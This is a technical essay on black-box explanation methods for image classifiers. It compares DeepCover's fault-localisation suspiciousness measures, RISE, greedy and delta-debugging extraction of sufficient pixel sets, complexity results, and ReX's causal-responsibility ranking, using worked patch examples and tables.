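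Sun and colleagues found roughly this pattern on ImageNet photographs. Explanations based on Ochiai, Tarantula and Zoltar were very similar in size, while those based on Wong-II differed. For the raccoon photograph, Ochiai and Zoltar produced similar explanations, Tarantula produced a smaller one, and Wong-II included more of the background. No measure was best for every image. Sun and colleagues made Tarantula the default in 2019 because its explanations looked the most intuitive for most images. That is a weak basis for choosing a measure, but the derivation above suggests that the choice matters little.

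The gap for Wong-II is still larger than one would expect from the published procedure. If each variant hides a random half of the pixels, a pixel is visible in about 1,000 of 2,000 variants, with a standard deviation of 22. Differences this small should produce almost no gap between Wong-II and Tarantula in a balanced suite. Visibility may have varied more in the real suites than the pseudocode implies, for example if the tool masked square blocks that had to fit inside the image. Such blocks cover the centre more often than the edges.

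The experimenter can also try every measure instead of choosing one, since they all use the same counts and need no new variants. The 2019 tool ran all four and reported the smallest explanation. Sun and colleagues note that others among the more than one hundred measures in the debugging literature might do better. But if every feature is visible in the same number of variants, any formula that rises with VK and falls with VC will rank the features in the same order.

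### The comparison with RISE

RISE has a different origin from SFL but scores pixels in a similar way. It averages the network's confidence in the label over the variants that show a pixel. If we replace each confidence with 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes, the average becomes VK/(VK + VC), which is 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.375 for D.

This ratio also occurs in debugging, where Naish and colleagues describe it as error detection accuracy, the share of a statement's runs that fail. It always ranks statements in the same order as Tarantula, even when visibility varies. A version of RISE that used only labels would therefore rank features as Tarantula does, apart from differences in how it draws its masks.

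Confidence can affect RISE's scores considerably, though. Suppose the network's confidence in "dog" is 0.8 whenever the four-patch rule holds and 0.2 otherwise, and showing the background patch D adds 0.1 in every variant without changing the top label. RISE now gives A 0.70, B and C 0.55, and D 0.525. D scores almost as high as B and C, even though they help decide the label and D does not. The SFL scores stay the same because the labels have not changed.

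Which result is better depends on what the user wants explained. D belongs in an explanation of why the network's confidence was so high, but not in an explanation of why the label was "dog" rather than something else. SFL's reliance on label changes can also be a weakness when the network's confidence is very high. A patch that always raises confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 may be the main evidence for the label, but SFL gives it no credit unless hiding it sometimes changes the label. DeepCover's generator reduces this problem by hiding more of the image until the label changes easily. RISE also needs access to the network's confidence, which a proprietary system may not provide.

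### What separate counts miss

Each score comes from one feature's counts. Naish and colleagues observe that these methods never combine counts from different statements, so they can miss influence that depends on a combination of statements.

Under a different rule for the four patches, the network outputs "dog" exactly when an odd number of A, B and C are visible. The full image shows all three, so its label is "dog". Eight of the 16 variants now keep that label. Each patch, including the irrelevant D, is visible in four of those eight and in four of the eight that lose the label, so all its counts are 4. Ochiai and Tarantula both give every patch 0.5, Wong-II gives 0, and Zoltar gives 0.0001.

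These are already all the possible variants, so generating more would not help. Counting outcomes for pairs of patches would not help either. If A and B are both visible, the answer is "dog" when C is visible and something else when C is hidden, so the variants again split evenly. Only the three patches together predict the outcome, so a search through combinations, like BEN's, would have to reach triples to find anything.

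The test suite still distinguishes D from A, B and C, because hiding any one of those three from the full image changes the answer and hiding D alone does not. The averages lose this contrast because showing A has the opposite effect in half of the other contexts. Causal responsibility starts from such individual changes, so it separates D from the rest.

A trained image classifier is unlikely to follow an odd-number rule. Cancellation requires that showing a feature sometimes restores the label and sometimes removes it. If revealing more of the image never loses the label, every feature that matters has a positive difference in rates, because showing it restores the label in at least one context and never removes it. Real networks do not strictly meet this condition. For example, a striped patch might support "tiger" beside orange fur but "zebra" beside a white flank. Partial cancellation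 is therefore plausible, and it would make a feature look weaker than it is without hiding it completely.

Redundancy may be a more common problem. Suppose any one of ten patches is enough for the label "dog", and each variant hides about half the patches at random. The label then changes only when all ten are hidden, which happens in about one variant in 1,024. For each of the ten patches, the label survives in every variant that shows it and in 511 of 512 that hide it, so the survival rates differ by only 0.002. A suite of 2,000 variants would contain about two that lost the label. Both would hide all ten patches, but by chance both would also hide about a quarter of the background patches, so the counts could not reliably distinguish the ten patches from the background.

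Here the amount of masking matters more than the choice of measure. If each variant hid 93% of the patches, the label would change about half the time, and the difference for each of the ten would rise to about 0.52. A generator that hides more whenever the label survives moves towards this level automatically. DeepCover's feedback rule therefore strengthens the contrast for interchangeable features as well as producing both outcomes. But no single masking level suits everything in an image. An image might contain ten interchangeable patches that reveal a dog, and also a group of patches that produces the label only when all of them are visible. With 93% of patches hidden, the whole group would rarely be visible.

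### Measures that are optimal for a single bug

Debugging researchers have compared formulas on benchmarks and proved some of them optimal under stated assumptions. The main assumption behind these proofs does not carry over well to neural networks, so they don't settle which measure to use there.

Naish and colleagues built a model program with two choices in a row. The first leads to one of two harmless statements. The second leads to either a correct statement or a buggy one, and the buggy one sometimes produces the right result. The harmless statements add noise, since one of them may happen to run in most of the failing tests. A measure scores 1 if it ranks the bug alone at the top, a half or a third if the bug ties with one or two other statements, and 0 if anything ranks above it. Naish and colleagues averaged this score over the possible mixes of test runs that include at least one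 failure, and drew 2.1 billion random mixes when there were too many to try them all.

| Measure | 10 tests | 100 tests | 100 tests, bug runs in 5–10% of them | 100 tests, bug runs in over 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (O and Op) | 81.1% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Zoltar | 80.0% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| Ochiai | 79.1% | 91.3% | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| Tarantula | 69.7% | 82.2% | 99.7% | 18.7% |
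| Wong-II | 67.6% | 75.2% | 99.5% | 30.5% |

The optimal measures rely on the fact that if a program has a single bug, every failing test must have run it. A statement that at least one failing test skipped therefore cannot be the bug. Measure O gives such statements −1 and ranks the others by how many passing tests did not run them. For a single bug, Op achieves the same result with a smooth formula. In the notation above, it is VK − VC/(C + 1), where C is the number of variants that changed the label. Op ranks features by VK first and uses VC only to break ties.

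Zoltar comes close to the optimal measures because its penalty of 10,000 lowers the rank of nearly every statement that a failing test skipped. Tarantula gives passing tests too much weight, so a harmless statement that few passing tests ran can rank above the bug. The optimal measures also did better than the earlier ones on the Siemens suite and on Space, a larger program.

*A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* reaches the same kind of formula from probability theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) takes three assumptions from earlier theoretical work: the code has one fault, it behaves the same way each time, and at least one test fails. If a test runs the faulty line, it fails with some probability p. If it does not, it never fails. Given the test results, the probability that a particular line is the fault is then proportional to

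0^HK × 1^HC × p^VK × (1 − p)^VC

with the counts named as for patches. The first factor is 1 if HK is zero and 0 otherwise, so a single failing test that skipped a line rules that line out. All the remaining lines ran in every failing test and have the same VK, so only the last factor separates them, and the line that the fewest passing tests ran comes first. As p approaches zero, even this distinction disappears, and the formula merely divides the lines into possible and impossible.

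In the first four-patch example, the calculation gives A a probability of 1 and the other patches 0. Measure O likewise gives A a score of 8 and the rest −1. Both identify A, which must be visible for the network to answer "dog", but they score B and C the same as D, the irrelevant background, even though at least one of B and C must also be visible. Op does better, giving A 5.8, B and C 3.6 each, and D 2.5.

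If A dropped out of the rule and either B or C were enough, O would fail altogether. Every patch would be hidden in some variant that kept the label, so all four would score −1. The Bayesian formula would give every patch a probability of zero, because no single patch can account for the data. This is probably normal for a photograph with several sufficient sets of pixels.

*Doric* (2018), a formal treatment of SFL, sets out a property that shows the disagreement clearly. A single-fault optimal measure must rank anything that ran in all the failing tests above anything that did not. Suppose one statement ran in all ten failing tests and also in 90 passing tests, while another ran in nine of the failing tests and no passing tests. If there is only one bug, the second statement cannot be the bug, because one test failed without running it. All four of DeepCover's measures nevertheless rank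 the second statement above the first. Ochiai, for instance, gives the second 0.95 and the first 0.32.

That order is better for an image. The second statement corresponds to a patch that was visible only in variants that kept the label, and the tenth variant presumably kept it because of some other part of the picture. The first statement corresponds to a patch that was visible in 90 variants that lost the label, so its presence does little to preserve the label. Ochiai's behaviour here counts as a defect under the theory, but it is useful when several causes can each produce the outcome.

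The other assumptions cause less trouble. An ordinary image classifier gives the same label each time it receives the same variant, and a generator that balances the outcomes provides plenty of variants that keep the label. Naish and colleagues point out that the program can contain more than one bug, as long as one of them runs in every failing test. An image meets the corresponding condition if one feature is indispensable, as A was. The experimenter cannot know in advance whether an image has such a feature, but a small patch is more likely to be indispensable than a single pixel.

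Tests on larger programs mostly support the theory in the cases it covers. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) found that measures designed for a single bug did best on average, for both artificial and real errors. Kulczynski2, which takes the plain average of the two shares that Ochiai multiplies, ranked first. It is only nearly optimal on the model program, where it scored 94.0% with 100 tests. It gives the four patches scores of 0.88, 0.58 and 0.44, almost the same as Ochiai's. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao show in *Spectral debugging* how to adapt measures that perform well on programs with several bugs so that they are also optimal when there is only one.

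Even where the single-bug condition holds for an image, an optimal measure probably has only a small advantage. The measures perform very differently on the model program because its statements run in different numbers of tests. An experimenter who masks an image can show every patch equally often, and then Op ranks the patches in the same order as Ochiai, Tarantula, Zoltar and Wong-II.

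## Extracting a sufficient set of features from the ranking

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a suspiciousness measure ranks all 50,176 pixels. The ranking has no natural cut-off, because scores from different images are not comparable. It also does not show whether the top few pixels together would produce the label. DeepCover resolves both problems by testing the top-ranked pixels on the network.

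### What counts as an explanation

Sun and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels. A set is sufficient if the network still gives the original label when the background colour covers the rest of the image, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In the earlier four-patch image, where "dog" requires A and at least one of B and C, the explanations are AB and AC. ABC is sufficient but not minimal, and A alone is not sufficient, although it has the top score.

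The definition is loosely adapted from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of causes and explanations. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out their conditions. The person asking must already accept that the event happened. The explanation must be a sufficient cause of the event in every situation the person considers possible where the explanation is true. It must also be minimal, meaning that no part of it is enough by itself, and the person must not know beforehand whether the explanation is true. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) illustrates minimality with a forest fire that either lightning or a match is enough to start. Each is an explanation on its own, but "lightning and a match" is not, because one of the two is superfluous.

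Sun and colleagues keep the conditions that an explanation must be sufficient, minimal and not obvious, but then set the third aside because it holds for all but extremely trivial images. They change the sufficiency condition more. Halpern and Pearl require an explanation to work across a range of situations, whereas DeepCover tests only one, in which a single colour covers the rest of the image.

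In the 2026 journal version of the ReX paper, Chockler and colleagues say that Halpern and Pearl's notion of explanation does not suit their purpose for this reason. They instead connect the definition to Halpern's account of an actual cause. If the network does not label the fully masked image "dog", a minimal set of pixels whose return restores that label is also a set whose absence caused the label to be missing. Chockler and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide as long as the fully masked image gets a different label from the original.

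*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls this kind of set a baseline sufficient reason and describes two alternatives. A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves the label with high probability when the other pixels take random values from a chosen distribution, and a robust one preserves it for all values of those pixels within a given range.

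The baseline version makes a weaker claim than the robust one, but a single run of the network is enough to check it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers the robust version, in which a set must preserve the network's answer whatever values the other features take. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, checking one such set is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Chockler and colleagues add that this stricter requirement gives less intuitive results on images.

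### Revealing features from the top

DeepCover builds its explanation greedily:

1. Start with every pixel masked.
2. Reveal the highest-ranked pixel that is still hidden.
3. Run the network.
4. If the original label has returned, report the visible pixels. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The procedure always ends with a sufficient set, because the full image has the original label. ReX uses the same procedure on a different ranking. Chockler and colleagues also apply it to rankings produced by competing tools, most of which return scores but no set.

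An invented image with six features shows why the result may not be minimal. The network keeps the label if B and C are both visible, or if A is visible with any of D, E and F. Over all 64 possible masks, the counts are:

| Feature | Visible, kept | Hidden, kept | Visible, changed | Hidden, changed | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 0.84 |
| B and C | 23 | 14 | 9 | 18 | 0.67 |
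| D, E and F | 20 | 17 | 12 | 15 | 0.58 |

The procedure reveals A, then B, then C. The label returns at the third step, so the procedure reports ABC, although B and C alone are enough.

The ranking is correct here, but its score averages a feature's effect over many combinations, and an explanation is one particular combination. A comes first because it belongs to three of the four minimal sufficient sets (AD, AE and AF). However, the procedure stops before it reaches D, E or F, and A adds nothing to B and C. More variants would not help, because the counts already cover every mask. Using another of DeepCover's measures would not help either, because all four give the same ranking when every feature is visible equally often.

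Revealing pixels one at a time is slow because an explanation that covers a tenth of the photograph takes about 5,000 runs, more than the 2,000 for the whole test suite. DeepCover's published running times suggest that the tool reveals pixels in larger steps. A binary search over the length of the ranked list would need about 16 runs. If the original label appears and disappears as more pixels are revealed, this search still finds a point where one more pixel restores the label, but it may not be the first one.

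The quality of the ranking also affects how long extraction takes. In Chockler and colleagues' timings, Grad-CAM produced its map almost instantly, but extraction then took about 4 seconds. ReX took 4 seconds to produce its ranking, but extraction took only about 2 more, and the resulting explanations were smaller.

### Pruning and delta debugging

A pruning pass can remove the spare feature by masking each feature of the reported set in turn and leaving it masked if the label stays the same. With ABC, masking A does not change the label, so A is removed. Masking either B or C after that changes the label, so both stay. The pass runs the network once per feature in the set, which means three runs here, about 20 for a tenth of an image divided into 196 patches, and about 5,000 for a tenth of the photograph's individual pixels.

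One pass is enough if revealing more of the image never makes the network lose the label. A feature needed in a larger set is then still needed after other features are removed, so removing anything from the final set would lose the label. Real networks do not always behave this way, so the experimenter may have to repeat the pass until it removes nothing. For a set of k features, this takes at most k(k + 1)/2 runs of the network, or about 12.5 million for 5,000 pixels.

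Even repeated passes guarantee only that no single remaining feature can be removed without losing the label. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) call this property 1-minimality in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. A 1-minimal set can still be larger than necessary. Under the earlier odd-number rule, ABC is sufficient and hiding any one of the three features loses the label, so pruning stops there, although A alone is sufficient.

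Zeller and Hildebrandt's delta debugging shrinks an input that makes a program fail. In a blog post, MacIver (2019) describes almost all such reducers as forms of local search, because finding the smallest failing input would generally require an exponential search. These reducers start from a known failing input and simplify it until no further change they try keeps it failing. DeepCover starts from a blank image and adds pixels, so only its pruning pass resembles them.

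With "keeps the label" in place of "still fails", delta debugging works as follows:

1. Divide the features into two groups.
2. Show each group alone. If one keeps the label, discard the rest and go back to step 1 with that group.
3. Otherwise, hide each group in turn. If the label survives without one of them, discard it and return to step 2 with the remaining groups, splitting the features in two again if only one group is left.
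4. Otherwise, divide the features into twice as many groups, or into single features if there are too few for that, and return to step 2. Stop if every group is already a single feature.

On the six features, it could run like this:

| Run | Visible | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | kept | discard D, E, F |
| 2 | A | changed | try the other group |
| 3 | B, C | kept | discard A |
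| 4 | B | changed | try the other group |
| 5 | C | changed | stop and report B, C |

Five runs give a minimal set without a ranking or a test suite, but the result depends on the grouping. A first group of A, D and E would have led to AD or AE.

For k features, delta debugging takes at most k² + 3k runs, or at most 2 log₂ k if a single feature is responsible and every variant that shows this feature keeps the label. For all 50,176 pixels, these limits are about 2.5 billion and 31. The lower limit is unrealistic for a photograph, because its label seldom depends on one pixel. A ranking can help by supplying a smaller starting set. If the greedy procedure reports 20 patches, delta debugging needs at most 460 further runs.

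The final stage of pruning can take most of the time. In one of Zeller and Hildebrandt's experiments, it took 494 tests to cut a random input that crashed the program Flex down to 2,122 characters, and over 10,000 more to remove another character. For an image, it may be sensible to stop pruning at patches instead of continuing to single pixels.

The same experiments show that shrinking in general can produce an input that fails for a different reason from the original. Two characters from a 1,000-character input were enough to crash Nroff, a text formatter. When Zeller and Hildebrandt also required the crash to happen at the same point in the code, through the same chain of function calls, the smallest input they found had 60 characters. Similarly, a few patches on a grey background may get the label "ibex" through a different computation than the whole photograph did, and a black-box method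 cannot check whether the two computations match.

### Why exact explanations are intractable

Checking by brute force that a set is minimal requires testing every smaller part of it. Zeller and Hildebrandt put this at 2^k − 2 tests for k elements, which is over a million for 20 patches. In 2020 Sun and colleagues argued that no efficient exact method exists, citing an earlier result that the explanation problem is DP-complete in causal models with yes-or-no variables. A DP problem combines a question in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof, with a question in co-NP, where a "no" answer has a short proof. A DP-complete problem is a DP problem at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

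Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of pixels is an explanation, by their definition, is co-NP-complete. This class is lower than DP but still intractable. Halpern's proof that actual causation is DP-complete uses variables that influence one another, whereas masking one pixel leaves the others unchanged. One run of the network therefore shows whether the set is sufficient, and only checking that it is minimal remains hard. Finding a smaller set that keeps the label proves that the original set is not minimal, but in general there is no comparably short proof that a set is minimal.

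The paper proves hardness by turning a known co-NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula over on/off variables has no solution, into a question about an image. The constructed image has one patch per variable, and a visible patch means that the variable is on. The classifier labels a partly masked variant "dog" exactly when the corresponding variable settings solve the formula. The rule is reversed for the full image, which is labelled "dog" only if turning every variable on does not solve the formula.

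The question is then whether the whole image is a minimal sufficient set:

- If the formula has no solution, only the full image is a "dog", so the answer is yes.
- If a setting with some switches off solves it, a smaller set is sufficient, so the answer is no.
- If only the all-on setting solves it, the full image is not a "dog", so the answer is again no.

Suppose there are two switches, p and q. The formula "p and not q" has a solution, so the variant that shows only p is labelled "dog" and the whole image is not minimal. The formula "p and not p" has no solution, so only the full image gets the label. An efficient test for explanations would therefore also be an efficient test for whether a formula has no solution, and most computer scientists believe no such test exists.

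This intractability result concerns the worst case. The proof uses a classifier that can gain and lose the label erratically as patches are revealed. If revealing more patches never loses the label, one pruning run per feature is enough to establish minimality. Photograph classifiers are probably closer to this case than to the one in the proof, so pruning is still worth doing, even though intractability is a good reason to give up on certainty.

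A minimal sufficient set need not be the smallest one, so finding the smallest is a different problem. If the six-feature rule were "B and C, or A, D and E", then ADE would be minimal although BC is smaller. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest baseline set is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, a common type. For an image of n pixels, even guaranteeing a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero. When ε is small, this guarantee is barely better than returning the whole image, which is always within a factor of n of the smallest non-empty set. Bassan and colleagues note that these limits do not directly determine how fast heuristic methods run in practice.

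Their own solution is to train the network to output a sufficient set along with its label. An extra output scores every feature, and those above a threshold form the set. During training, the network runs again with all other features masked, and the training objective penalises large sets and any change in the label. This avoids searching for a set but requires a specially trained network, so it cannot explain an existing model.

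*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) connects the difficulty of probabilistic explanations to the same erratic behaviour. Fixing one more feature can lower the chance that a single input keeps its label, but it never lowers the average of that chance over a dataset. An algorithm that uses the average can therefore find a minimal set in polynomial time. However, such a set describes the model's general behaviour and does not explain any one label.

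### Whether redundancy does harm

Sun and colleagues accept that DeepCover's sets may not be minimal but expect little redundancy, because high-ranked pixels have a larger effect on the label. The six-feature example counts against this argument, since the redundant feature has the largest average effect.

The procedure stops as soon as the label returns, so the network favours that label by only a narrow margin. Hiding any pixel that helps by more than this margin would lose the label again. The removable pixels should therefore be mostly those that have little effect with this background or count against the label. There may still be many of them, because some irrelevant pixels get high scores by chance in a suite of 2,000 variants.

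Sun and colleagues say their result matches an exact explanation in most cases, but they do not report how many pixels a pruning pass would remove. They measure redundancy by counting the pixels they must mask, from the top of the ranking down, before the label changes. This count does not test whether the extracted set contains unnecessary pixels. In the six-feature image, masking A and B changes the label, which is evidence that the ranking is good but does not show that A is unnecessary in ABC.

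Their other defence is a psychological study, cited as evidence that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. Whether that preference matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to recognise the dog may prefer to see its whole head, but someone checking whether a network relies on a hospital's stamp in an X-ray needs to know whether the label would stay the same without the stamp. The defence also weakens Sun and colleagues' own evaluation, which uses small size as a sign of quality, though they caution that smaller is not always better.

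Chockler and colleagues argue that ReX's explanations are already too small for further reduction to be useful. They report that the explanations average 3% to 5% of the image, but on a vision transformer, another type of image network, the averages for their four datasets ranged from 14% to 22%. Pruning seems worthwhile in either case, at least at the level of patches, because a viewer can add context to a minimal set but can't tell by looking which parts of a redundant one are unnecessary.

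### When the blank image keeps the label

Sun and colleagues state that an explanation cannot be empty because an empty set would not be sufficient. This assumes that the fully masked image gets a different label from the original. But a classifier has to give the masked image, a plain grey rectangle, some label, and it may be the one being explained. The empty set is then sufficient, and it is the only minimal set because every other set contains it. Chockler and colleagues accept this consequence of the definition.

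The published greedy procedure cannot return the empty set, because it reveals the top-ranked pixel before it first runs the network. If the network already assigns the label to a blank grey image, it will probably still do so with one original pixel added. The tool would then report a one-pixel explanation, which a user could mistake for an important finding about the network. Running the network on the blank image first prevents this mistake. Delta debugging has the same safeguard, since it requires that the empty input does not cause the failure.

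An empty explanation is correct under the definition, because the network gives this label on this background even when none of the photograph is visible. However, the photograph may still contain strong evidence for the label, which the empty set does not show. The experimenter can look for that evidence by choosing a masking value for which the blank image gets a different label.

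## Ranking features by causal responsibility

In 2021, three of DeepCover's four authors replaced the counts it used to rank pixels with a score from the theory of causation. They also changed how the tool masks an image, but kept the greedy extraction step.

### Explaining objects that are partly hidden

*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) starts from a weakness in earlier tools, which often included the obstruction when explaining the label of a partly hidden object. Photographs in ImageNet mostly show their object clearly, so the pixels that explain the label usually form one connected region. But if a person walks in front of a bus, or dirt sticks to the lens, the relevant pixels may lie in separate places, with an obstruction between them that a good explanation should leave out.

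The Compositional Explanation Tool (CET) divides the image into four rectangles, runs the network on combinations of them, and scores each rectangle. It then divides every rectangle that scored above zero into four smaller ones and repeats the test. It stops when a rectangle's height or width falls below a tenth of the image's, or when all four parts score the same. One random division gives a coarse result, so CET starts from 50 and combines the scores.

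The score is the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on this one. Suppose three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Each vote would be decisive only if the other two voters had abstained, so k is 2 and each vote has a responsibility of 1/3. If the candidate had received only one vote, that vote would have a responsibility of 1. Something that could not have made a difference under any such change has a responsibility of 0.

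In an image, the changes are masks that hide rectangles of pixels. A rectangle has a responsibility of 1 if hiding it alone changes the label, and 1/2 if the experimenter must hide one other rectangle first.

### CET against DeepCover

Both tools extract their explanations greedily from a ranking, so differences between their results should come mainly from the ranking. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), the conference version of the work, makes the most direct comparison and calls CET "DC-Causal". It used photographs of partly hidden objects from MS-COCO and a network designed for such pictures. CET's explanations covered less than 13% of the image on average, against 37.8% for DeepCover. Given only the top 20% of pixels in CET's ranking, the network was correct 80% of the time, an improvement of more than 20% over DeepCover's ranking. Nobody had marked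 the correct explanations for these photographs, so the comparison had to use small size as a proxy for quality.

The Photo Bombing dataset consists of ImageNet photographs with patches planted over parts of the objects, which gives a test with a known answer. More than 60% of CET's explanations did not overlap the patch at all, almost 20% better than RISE, which came second. DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the patches much more. The conference version attributes this overlap to the new method, which contradicts its own result for CET and is probably a mistake made when the tools were renamed.

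DeepCover did slightly better than CET when nothing blocked the object. The Roaming Panda collection contains ImageNet photographs with a red panda pasted in. Chockler and colleagues counted an explanation as successful if its overlap with the panda was more than half of the area the two covered together. DeepCover succeeded on 76.7% of the images, CET on 72.3%, a masking tool called Extremal on 70.7% and RISE on 55.8%. CET's advantage over counting therefore seems to be specific to obstructed objects.

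It is also unclear how much of that advantage comes from responsibility. CET changed both the masks and the score, and whole rectangles give a much stronger contrast than scattered pixels. Calculating Ochiai scores from the same combinations of rectangles, then subdividing the highest-scoring rectangles, would separate the two changes, but neither 2021 paper reports this comparison. CET may also have used more network runs. With two levels of division, one start takes up to 15 + 4 × 15 = 75 runs, so 50 starts take up to 3,750, compared with 2,000 for DeepCover's standard suite.

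Chockler and colleagues report two further checks on the method. On images of only 4 by 4 pixels, where all 65,536 masks can be tried, more than 96% of its explanations were optimal. This supports the approximation, but such small images need only two levels of division, so the figure may not carry over to photographs. They also varied the masking colour from black to white and found that the average overlap with the planted patches changed by less than 4%. They concluded that the colour has little or no effect. However, an explanation can change completely while staying outside the patch, and the overlap measure would miss this. In the later experiments with ReX described above, changing the masking value replaced between 22% and 44% of the explanation's pixels.

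### ReX's causal model

ReX developed from CET. The project treats the whole line of work as one, and its *Background information* page lists the 2020 DeepCover paper as the first paper on ReX. The 2026 journal paper by Chockler and colleagues gives the full account and describes the network as a causal model with two layers.

A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine their values. In ReX's model, each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a masking value replaces it. The output variable is 1 if the network gives the masked image its original label and 0 otherwise. The equation for the output contains the whole network, which suits a black-box method. No equation connects one pixel to another.

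The theory of actual causality asks whether one particular event caused another, as opposed to whether events of one kind tend to cause events of another kind. Halpern's 2015 definition has three conditions:

- Both events happened.
- Changing the first event would have prevented the second, possibly while some other variables are held at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the first event meets the second condition.

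Holding variables fixed matters when one variable influences another. In ReX's model, pixels don't influence one another, so the experimenter only has to switch a set of pixels and see whether the output changes.

The 2026 paper redefines a pixel's responsibility as one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does, where an explanation is a minimal sufficient set. The 2021 definition started from the full image, and the score depended on how much else the experimenter had to hide before the pixel became decisive. The new definition starts from a blank image and depends on how many other pixels must also be visible to produce the label. In the election example, each of the three votes had a responsibility of 1/3 under the old definition but has a responsibility of 1 under the new one, because any one vote is enough when nobody else votes.

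### How ReX ranks the pixels

Chockler and colleagues prove that calculating exact responsibility is intractable, so ReX approximates it:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network on each combination of visible rectangles, with the rest masked. Leaving out the blank image and the full one, there are 14.
3. Calculate each rectangle's responsibility from the results.
4. Take a combination that kept the label and divide its rectangles into four again. If the combination contains two rectangles, keep one visible while dividing the other, then swap them.
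5. Return to step 2 with the new rectangles. Stop when a rectangle contains fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
6. Share each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
7. Repeat from 20 random starts, average the results, and rank the pixels.

ReX uses four rectangles because they are easy to generate at random and their combinations usually fit into one batch for the network. More rectangles would add little, since later divisions produce the finer detail.

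By default, ReX subdivides only the smallest combination that kept the label. In the four-patch image, where "dog" requires A and at least one of B and C, the candidates include AB, AC and ABC. If AB covers the smallest area, ReX keeps A visible while it divides B, then keeps B visible while it divides A. ReX never examines C in detail from this start. Another random start may divide the image differently and lead ReX to examine the area in C instead, which is one reason to average over 20 starts.

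In one of the paper's examples, a person stands in front of a bus. A single start produced a crude map of the relevant areas. With more starts, the map developed two peaks, one on each side of the person.

The pixel scores from step 6 are no longer responsibilities as defined. Each pixel in an 8-pixel rectangle with a responsibility of 1/2 gets a score of about 0.06. A quarter of a 224 by 224 image contains 12,544 pixels, so even a responsibility of 1 gives each of them only 0.00008. The ranking therefore strongly favours pixels in areas that ReX narrowed down. This probably helps keep ReX's explanations small, but a pixel's final score doesn't indicate the size of the smallest explanation that contains it.

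### Two versions of responsibility in one paper

The definition and the algorithm in the 2026 paper give different results for the four-patch image. The image's explanations are AB and AC, each with two patches, so under the definition A, B and C each have a responsibility of 1/2, and D, the background, has a responsibility of 0.

The description of step 3 still follows the 2021 approach, which is to find a variant of the image that shows the rectangle and keeps the original label, but loses that label once the rectangle is hidden too. The rectangle's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of rectangles already hidden in such a variant. Hiding A from the full image changes the label, so A scores 1. Hiding B changes the label only if C is already hidden, so B scores 1/2, and so does C. D scores 0.

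The gap arises because A is necessary for the label but not sufficient. Masking A alone in the full image changes the label, but producing the label from a blank image requires revealing B or C as well as A.

In the paper's example of two rectangles that are both required, each has a responsibility of 0.5, which matches the definition, but the rule in the text would give each a score of 1. Another problem is that the pseudocode omits the condition that hiding the rectangle must change the label, so a literal implementation gives all four patches the same score, including the background. Anyone who reimplements ReX should decide which version they want and test it on a small example.

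The rule in the text ranks A first, as the counts do, whereas the definition cannot distinguish an indispensable patch from one that has a substitute. But the definition better fits the aim of finding sufficient sets, because it scores a pixel by the size of a set that the tool might report.

### What the search costs and what it can miss

Chockler and colleagues show that the number of network runs is at most proportional to 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of rectangles in each division, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starts. With s = 4, n = 50,176 and N = 20, this product is about 16 million. The number of runs grows at most linearly with the size of the image, but the bound is far too high to be a practical estimate.

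The default settings need far fewer runs. If each division produced four equal parts and each start followed a single rectangle, seven divisions would reduce the image to fewer than 10 pixels. At 14 runs per division, 20 starts would take 1,960 runs, almost exactly the number of tests in DeepCover's standard suite. Following combinations of several rectangles would take more runs, because ReX has to divide each rectangle in turn.

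ReX makes these savings by discarding rectangles with low responsibility, so it works well only if the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues argue that this assumption holds in practice because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, though they accept that it could fail, especially for images altered to deceive the network.

A milder problem occurs when the relevant object lies in the centre of the image and each quarter contains part of it. All four rectangles may then have the same responsibility. In that case the division gives no useful information, and ReX starts again with a different division.

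ReX fails more seriously on the odd-number rule from the chapter on counting, where the network outputs "dog" exactly when an odd number of A, B and C are visible. Suppose one rectangle contains A and B, and another contains C. Showing or hiding A and B together never changes whether the number is odd, so their rectangle has a responsibility of 0. ReX discards it, although A alone would produce the label. Repeated starts reduce this risk, because a different random division could separate A from B, but they don't remove it.

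### Responsibility and counts on the same images

Responsibility handles the odd-number case, where the counts fail, if A, B, C and D are in separate rectangles. Each of A, B and C is an explanation by itself, so each has a responsibility of 1. Adding D to a variant never restores the label, so D has a responsibility of 0. The rule in the algorithm's text gives the same values, because hiding A, B or C from the full image changes the label and hiding D does not.

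| Rule and patch | Ochiai | Difference in rates | Responsibility by the definition | Responsibility by the algorithm's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-patch rule: A | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Four-patch rule: B and C | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Four-patch rule: D | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd-number rule: A, B and C | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd-number rule: D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

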